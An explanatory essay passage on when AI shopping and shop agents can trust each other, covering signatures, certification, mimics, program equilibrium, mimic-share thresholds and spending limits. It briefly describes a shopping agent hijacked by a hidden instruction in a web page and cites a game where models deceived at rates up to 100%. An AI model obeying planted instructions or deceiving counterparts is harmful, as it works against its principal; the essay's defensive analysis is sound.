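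### From "it is an AI" to "I can rely on it"

Suppose a shopping agent learns that the shop's representative is an AI too. It might treat this as a reason for trust, by an argument like the following, in which "principal" means the person or organisation an agent acts for:

1. The counterpart is verifiably an AI.
2. Being an AI predicts how it will behave.
3. That behaviour suits my principal.
4. So I may rely on it.

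**Is the counterpart verifiably an AI?** A signature shows only that somebody used a key. Certification by a payment network is better evidence that the visitor is an AI, because the network has reviewed the agent. But if a thief copies the agent's private key, a simple script can send requests with valid signatures until shops stop accepting the key. A shop would then be wrong about both who is visiting and whether the visitor is an AI.

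Predicting an agent's behavior from the fact that it is an AI is probably the weakest step. In Casey and colleagues' game with the death room, deception rates ranged from 6% to 100% across eight models, so knowing only that an agent is an AI helps very little. Knowing the model or operator is more useful, especially if it has a long record of good conduct.

A valid signature doesn't show whether an agent has been hijacked. If a well-known shopping agent follows a hidden instruction in a web page, its next request still carries a genuine signature from a reputable company. Nobody has stolen a key, and the visitor really is an AI. The recipient can detect the problem only from the request itself, for example if a customer who wanted shoes appears to be ordering forty gift cards.

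A record also predicts little if the operator loses little by abandoning it and starting again under a new domain. A dishonest operator can build up a record by filling twenty small orders honestly, then disappear with the payment for a large one. Shops and agents can protect themselves by treating every newcomer with suspicion, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

**Does that behaviour suit my principal?** An AI agent can be honest and predictable and still work against another agent's principal. For example, a shop's agent might always try to get the highest price a customer will accept, so a shopping agent that told it the user's budget would be making an expensive mistake. The shop and the user may both want the parcel to arrive on Friday, but they want different prices.

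Agents can rely too much on agreement among several counterparts. Suppose a shopping agent asks three other agents whether a shop is reliable, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one operator runs all three and they always give the same answer, all three are wrong in 20% of cases. Valid signatures from three domains can't rule this out, since one operator can own all three domains.

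### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson used a model of evolution to analyse a similar problem in 1990. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the player it exploits earns 0. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. Suppose a few mutants appear that make a signal, cooperate with anyone who makes it too, and defect against everyone else. They earn 3 with each other and 1 with the rest, so they do better than the others and spread.

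Robson called this signal a secret handshake. It stops working when a second kind of mutant makes the same signal but defects. These mimics earn 5 whenever they meet an honest signaller, so they spread in turn, and cooperation collapses.

A handshake can last if agents gain nothing by faking it. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does. A mimic that signals "stag" and then goes after a hare gets 1 instead of 3. GibberLink resembles this game because both agents benefit from using the same code. Paying in advance is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma because a dishonest seller can keep both the money and the goods.

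Any program can send the signal "I am an AI." Certification makes the signal harder to fake, and a payment network can withdraw certification from an agent that cheats. But certification also makes the signal more valuable, so impostors have more reason to get certified or steal a certified agent's key.

### Reading the other program

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a form of cooperation that needs no label. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that plays the game once, and each program can read the other's text before it moves. A player could submit this one:

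```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own, the programs cooperate and each player earns 3. A player who secretly submitted a program that always defects would earn only 1, because the texts would no longer match and the other program would defect too. Neither player can gain by changing programs while the other keeps theirs, so Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

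A mimic can't exploit this program, because it can pass the comparison only if it has exactly the same text, and a program with that text also cooperates. The handshake doesn't have this protection, because a player can make the signal and still choose either move.

Today's agents don't meet the conditions for this. A2A keeps the counterpart's model and plans hidden. Even if an agent sent its whole program, the receiver would need proof that this was the program running. A complete copy of a language model also wouldn't be enough to predict how it will act, since that depends on its instructions and on everything it reads during the task too. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, some models cooperated because of a similarity score that was only noise, which is far from Tennenholtz's standard.

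The idea is more practical for small, fixed programs. Two agents could agree to use a short payment program that holds the buyer's money until a courier confirms delivery. If both can read the program and confirm that it is the one running, they need to trust each other much less.

### How many mimics are too many

Without access to the other program, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to meet a mimic. Suppose that dealing with an honest agent gains its principal 3, dealing with a mimic loses 5, and walking away gains nothing. If m is the share of mimics, the average result of a deal is:

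```
3(1 − m) − 5m = 3 − 8m
```

Dealing therefore pays only if mimics make up less than 3/8, or 37.5%, of the agents it might deal with.

A credential's usefulness depends on the share of mimics among the agents that pass its check. In a hypothetical population of 50 honest agents and 50 mimics, dealing with an agent at random loses 1 on average. If 45 honest agents and 10 mimics have the credential, mimics are only 18% of those that pass, and the average deal with one of them gains about 1.5. If 40 mimics instead of 10 later have the credential, their share rises to 47% and the average deal loses about 0.8. An agent that still relied on last year's results would then be losing money, even though the check hasn't changed.

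The threshold also depends on how much a mimic can take. If the gain from an honest deal stays at 3, the limits are:

| Loss from dealing with a mimic | Dealing pays if the share of mimics is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 75% |

An agent that can reduce its possible loss from 5 to 1 can safely deal with a much less trustworthy group of agents, even if it gets no better at identifying them.

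### Limiting the action instead

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) argues that these organisations can't count on knowing whether an agent is using their service. They should therefore treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person took the action. Before allowing any important action, they should have safeguards in place that work whether a person or an agent is acting, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

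A $100 cap limits the damage from a stolen key, a hijacked agent or a person who has guessed a password, even if nobody has correctly identified the cause. Payment networks already use such limits. According to Mastercard's guide, a certified agent never handles the customer's card number. It receives a token, a substitute number that the network may restrict to one purchase, one shop or a short period, so that a hijacked agent can't go on to spend the money elsewhere.

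Limits don't prevent every harm. An agent with permission to spend $100 on shoes can buy the wrong pair for $99. A clinic can't take back a medical record after sending it to the wrong party. Confirmations don't help if an agent asks for so many that its user approves them without reading.

Volume is another problem. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform launched to file them. Each objection might be within the taxpayer's rights, so a limit on each action wouldn't reduce the work. He accepts that his approach won't deal with all of this.

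Loosemore also wants services to check identity where an agent offers evidence of it. His diagram for agent requests includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which can work on a channel reserved for agents. On an ordinary website, the rule would also turn away human customers, who don't sign their requests. Many agents won't arrive through a separate channel, according to the briefing.

Checking an agent's authority requires some identity information. A shop can't rely on a permission to spend $80 on shoes unless it can tell who gave the permission and to which agent. It can confirm both without knowing whether the agent is an AI. It also needs to know whether the permission has expired or the customer has withdrawn it.

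A verified identity is also useful after something goes wrong. In March 2026 Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google. The framework links the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in a record that is hard to alter. If the customer asked for one pair of shoes and the agent bought two, the record should help show that the agent made the mistake. It can't prevent the purchase, but it helps the customer, the shop and the bank decide who should pay.

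A known operator can also fix the fault, and a shop can block that operator's agent without blocking everyone else's. According to Mastercard's guide, American Express covers its cardholders against losses from errors by registered AI agents, but not by unregistered ones.
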